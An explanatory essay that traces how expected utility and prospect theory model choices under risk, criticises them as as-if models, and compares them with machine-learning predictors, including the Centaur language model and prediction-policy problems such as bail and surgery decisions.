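Suppose a ticket gives a 5 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise pays nothing, so its average payout is $5. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that people weigh the *utility* of money, its value to them, which rises more slowly as the sum grows. He wanted to explain the St Petersburg paradox, in which nobody would pay much to play a game with an infinite average payout. According to *expected utility theory*, people multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and choose the lottery with the highest total. If the utility of z dollars is z^0.8, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.05 × 100^0.8, or 1.99, which is the utility of a sure $2.36.

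Yet many people will pay more than the average payout for a small chance of a large prize. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory* in 1979 and a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. They kept the multiplying and adding but made three changes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, losses count for more than equal gains, and a decision weight w(p) replaces each probability p. One common formula for the weight is

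w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.6, a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.146 and a 95 per cent chance a weight of 0.854. The table gives the ticket's certainty equivalent under both theories, where the value of an amount of money z is z^0.8.

| Chance of $100 | Average payout | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $5 | $2.36 | $9.02 |
| 95 per cent | $95 | $93.79 | $82.10 |

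Under prospect theory, the same person overpays for a long shot and gives up about $13 to avoid a small risk of getting nothing.

Kahneman and Tversky also found choices that no utility function can explain. Most people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four shows that 0.25 × u(3,000) is greater than 0.2 × u(4,000), which contradicts the second choice. Prospect theory, with the same parameters as in the table, predicts both choices.

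### A theory under repair

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, call this history a "repair program". Average payouts failed to predict people's choices, so Bernoulli transformed the amounts of money. Expected utility failed on choices like the one between 3,000 and 4,000, so prospect theory transformed the probabilities as well. Each repair added parameters and kept the assumption that people weigh and add everything. Behavioural economists promised a more realistic psychology than the older theory's, but their formulas require harder calculations, which hardly anyone believes people make. Berg and Gigerenzer conclude that the field relies on the same as-if claims as Friedman did.

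They make the same complaint about a well-known model of fairness, which adds weights for being richer or poorer than other people, and about a model of impatience, which adds a parameter that reduces the weight of everything except the present. They also accuse behavioural economists of confusing fit with prediction. Their main evidence comes from 100 pairs of gambles. Cumulative prospect theory matched the majority's choice in 99 per cent of the pairs when its parameters were fitted to those pairs, and in 75 per cent when it used the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated in 1992.

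The *priority heuristic*, a rule with no adjustable parameters, matched 85 per cent. Someone who follows it first compares the worst outcomes, and takes the gamble with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise the person takes the gamble with the smaller chance of its worst outcome, if the chances differ by at least 10 percentage points. If they don't, the person takes the gamble with the larger prize. The rule gives both majority choices that Kahneman and Tversky found. It leads to the sure 3,000 at the first step, and to the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 at the last, because the chances of getting nothing, 80 and 75 per cent, are only 5 points apart.

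The priority heuristic also needs something like an as-if defence, because it isn't a plain description of how people think. It isn't meant for easy choices, in which one gamble's average payout is at least twice the other's, so a person would already need a rough idea of both averages to know whether to use it.

The fall from 99 to 75 per cent doesn't show that the parameters are worthless either, because the 1992 estimates were based on other people's choices. Glockner and Pachur (2012) fitted prospect theory to each participant's choices in two sessions a week apart. The parameters were correlated between sessions, and the formulas fitted to each person predicted that person's choices better than fixed parameters, average payouts or heuristics did. A week is a short time, but overfitted parameters would not have been correlated even over that interval.

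Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, measured how much of prospect theory's accuracy comes from fitting. The study builds on a measure called *completeness*. If a naive guess has an error of 10, the best possible predictor an error of 6 and a theory an error of 7, the theory has closed three-quarters of the gap, so its completeness is 75 per cent. Einsiedler took parameter values from earlier research instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted, so about a third of its measured success depended on fitting. Expected utility kept 85 per cent, and a third theory, in which people dislike getting less than they expected, kept only 3 per cent. Yet neither rival was more accurate than prospect theory or ruled out more conceivable behaviour.

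A close fit means little if the formula could have fitted almost anything. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes how she and two colleagues fitted prospect theory to randomly generated behaviour. On a scale where 0 means that a theory can imitate any pattern and 1 means that it does no better than a crude baseline, prospect theory scored 0.28 for lotteries with two outcomes. Its good fit to such lotteries is therefore weak evidence for it. Lotteries with more outcomes are a stricter test, because prospect theory allows fewer patterns there.

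Berg and Gigerenzer are therefore right that prospect theory is an as-if model, and that economists often reported its fit as if it were a forecast. But the fitted parameters also predict, imperfectly, the choices of new people and choices made in later weeks, so the as-if criticism weakens the theory's claim to psychological realism more than it weakens its predictions.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

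Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a test of these formulas in *Science* in 2021. They collected online choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments had covered, and trained neural networks that were constrained to different degrees. One network was constrained to follow expected utility theory but could learn any utility function. Another could also learn any weighting of probabilities. The least constrained network could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair.

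Liang reports that the network with free probability weights predicted slightly better than the one without, and better than prospect theory with the usual formulas. The least constrained network predicted best. Peterson and colleagues then found a simpler model that was nearly as good. It contains two utility functions and two weighting functions and switches between them from problem to problem. This suggests that people weigh money and chance differently depending on the choice, which a single formula with fixed parameters cannot reproduce.

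Some of what the networks learned may have been specific to those participants. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues trained networks on Peterson's data and on an earlier laboratory study, and tested each on the other's choices. Peterson's online participants chose nearly at random surprisingly often, even when one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect. Thomas and colleagues attributed this to inattention or other noise. When they added noise to a network trained on the laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them.

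### Fitted in one experiment, tested in another

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) made this kind of test systematic. It used certainty equivalents from 44 groups of people in 14 published studies to compare expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two *black-box* methods, which are flexible and not based on economic theory. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into sets by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize is above $50, and predicts the average answer for each set. The other was kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar lotteries.

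When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same group, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the second group itself. A score of 1 matches that smallest error, and a score of 2 means an error twice as large. The 44 groups give 1,892 ordered pairs. Excluding the best and worst 5 per cent of scores, prospect theory's ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42. The black boxes often predicted as well as the theories, but their bad forecasts were much worse.

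Andrews and colleagues give an example of why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. An economist can choose a utility function that predicts exactly $3, and a decision tree can learn to predict the same. The next group values a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $20 and a 90 per cent chance of $10 at $11. The utility function predicts a little under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the lottery's worst outcome of $10.

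Flexibility is only part of the explanation, since prospect theory is also flexible on lotteries of this kind. In one of the 14 studies, researchers gave people in 30 countries almost exactly the same lotteries. When trained on one of those 30 groups and tested on another, the theories and the black boxes had about the same errors. The theories' advantage came from predicting lotteries that were not in the training data. In three of the 44 groups, everyone saw the same pair of prizes with different probabilities. Training on one of these three gave the random forest an expected error about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other group.

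So the formulas helped with new lotteries but not with new people. If Brazilians value a lottery differently from Germans, both prospect theory and a random forest fitted to Germans will be wrong about Brazilians. Sober's defence of simple false models does not explain the result, because it concerns new data from the same source, where the flexible methods did better. The formulas did better on new lotteries because they relate one lottery to another. Even if they are false in other ways, they correctly imply that people value a lottery more when its prizes or its chances of winning rise, which is as true of new lotteries as of old ones. The network trained on undisturbed orbits had no comparable principle to help it with a planet like Uranus.

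The study's statistical guarantees are also limited because they assume that the new group comes from the same pool of possible groups as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues note that the periods before and after a policy change, as in McFadden's forecast for San Francisco's railway, probably do not meet this condition. An economist would need a record of many past forecasts of that kind to know how far to trust the next one.

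In Liang's survey, neither economic models nor machine learning predicts better in every setting. Economic models come close to the best possible accuracy for certainty equivalents of simple lotteries and for average cooperation in a repeated game. They fall well short for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for the first moves people make in an unfamiliar game. In one case, economists examined the games where an algorithm was right and their own model was wrong, and saw that players were avoiding risk. After they added risk aversion to the model, it predicted as well as the algorithm. Liang also cites a study of payments to families that keep their children in school, in which structural models led to better policy recommendations for new places than black-box models did.

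Researchers can also combine economic models with machine learning. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network first on artificial option prices from an economic model and then on real prices. This network outperformed both the economic model and a network trained only on real data, especially in small samples and unstable markets. The economic model's assumptions were probably false, but they were useful where data were scarce or conditions had changed.

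### A language model trained on psychology experiments

In July 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature* as a general model of human behaviour. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and did. The experiments contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. To make Centaur, the researchers further trained Llama, a language model made by Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it.

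Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than psychologists' specialised models did in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, while the specialised models assigned about 57 per cent.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding suspected that Centaur was not using the instructions as a participant does. They deleted the instructions from several tasks, or replaced them with an order to always give one particular answer. A model that followed the new order would no longer match the original participants, who had never received it. In some tasks Centaur still matched them better than the specialised models did. Its predictions were generally best with the original instructions, so the instructions affected its predictions, but less than they would affect a person's answers. Hanbo Xie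 and Jian-Qiao Zhu removed the task description and similarly found that Centaur predicted well from participants' past choices.

Past choices can help predict later ones. Suppose a participant picks the left of two slot machines nine times in ten. The rule "same as last time" is then right 82 per cent of the time, and applying it requires no knowledge of slot machines. If the experimenter announces that the left machine is now empty, the participant will switch at once, but the rule will still predict left.

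Binz and colleagues answer such worries with tests in the *Nature* paper. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the story around a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, when a task had three options instead of two, and on logic problems, which they had kept out of the training data. They also had Centaur produce whole sequences of choices without giving it any human choices to continue from. In a task about when to try an unfamiliar option, the results resembled human behaviour.

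These tests rule out the simplest explanation, that Centaur only repeats patterns from particular experiments, but they don't show how it behaves under conditions further from its training data. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while most people manage about seven. A group led by Sabrina Namazova found that the behaviour Centaur generated often differed systematically from people's, even in tasks where it predicted the next human choice well. Researchers therefore have good reason to use Centaur to forecast the next choice in a running experiment, but not yet to try out new instructions before paying for participants.

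### Umbrellas and rain dances

In 2015 Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer argued that economists had neglected decisions for which a forecast is enough, which they called *prediction policy problems*. For example, someone who sees clouds needs only a forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know what causes rain.

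Their formula separates the two. Let π be the payoff, x the decision and y the uncertain outcome. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂x).

The first term is the direct effect of the decision, which may depend on y. An umbrella is useful if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't, so deciding whether to carry one requires a forecast of y. The second term contains ∂y/∂x, the effect of the decision on the outcome. This effect is zero for the umbrella, which doesn't change whether it rains, but it matters for a rain dance, which is meant to cause rain.

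Kleinberg and colleagues mainly applied machine learning to hip and knee replacement, training a program on American insurance records to predict which patients would die. Patients go through months of painful recovery before they benefit, so the operation does little for someone who will die of other causes within the year. Among the 1 per cent of patients the program rated as most at risk, more than half died within a year of the operation. The predictions were enough to show that other patients could have benefited more from the surgery, even without an explanation of the deaths.

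In 2018 Kleinberg and others applied the idea to judges who decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. In their simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. The comparison was difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But some judges are more lenient than others, so the records of defendants whom only the lenient judges released gave some evidence about the people whom stricter judges had jailed.

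In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) proposes prediction as a scientific goal in its own right and cites Friedman as a forerunner. He reviews machine-learning forecasts of unemployment, consumer demand, tax evasion and other outcomes, and argues that economists should not treat such work as inferior to explanation. But he accepts that Lucas's critique applies to these forecasts.

Friedman wanted a theory to predict the effects of a change, such as a cigarette tax, and machine learning is weakest at this kind of prediction. The economist Susan Athey gives the example of a hotel whose records show that high prices go with full rooms, because managers raise prices in the busy season. A program trained on those records will correctly predict a full hotel from a high price. But a manager who doubled the price in the slow season, expecting that to fill the hotel, would end up with empty rooms.

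A shop ordering stock or a hospital scheduling nurses for next week needs only a forecast, as long as next week resembles the weeks in its records. A surgeon choosing among patients also needs only a forecast of who is likely to die of something else, because the operation has little effect on that. A government deciding whether to introduce a tax or subsidy, or whether to allow a merger, needs an experiment or a structural model to estimate the effect of the decision itself.

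A tax agency that wants to find this year's evaders can train a program on data about last year's and send inspectors wherever it predicts fraud. The inspections then give evaders a reason to learn which returns attract attention and to fill in theirs differently. A forecast that was accurate in the first year can be poor by the third because the agency used it.
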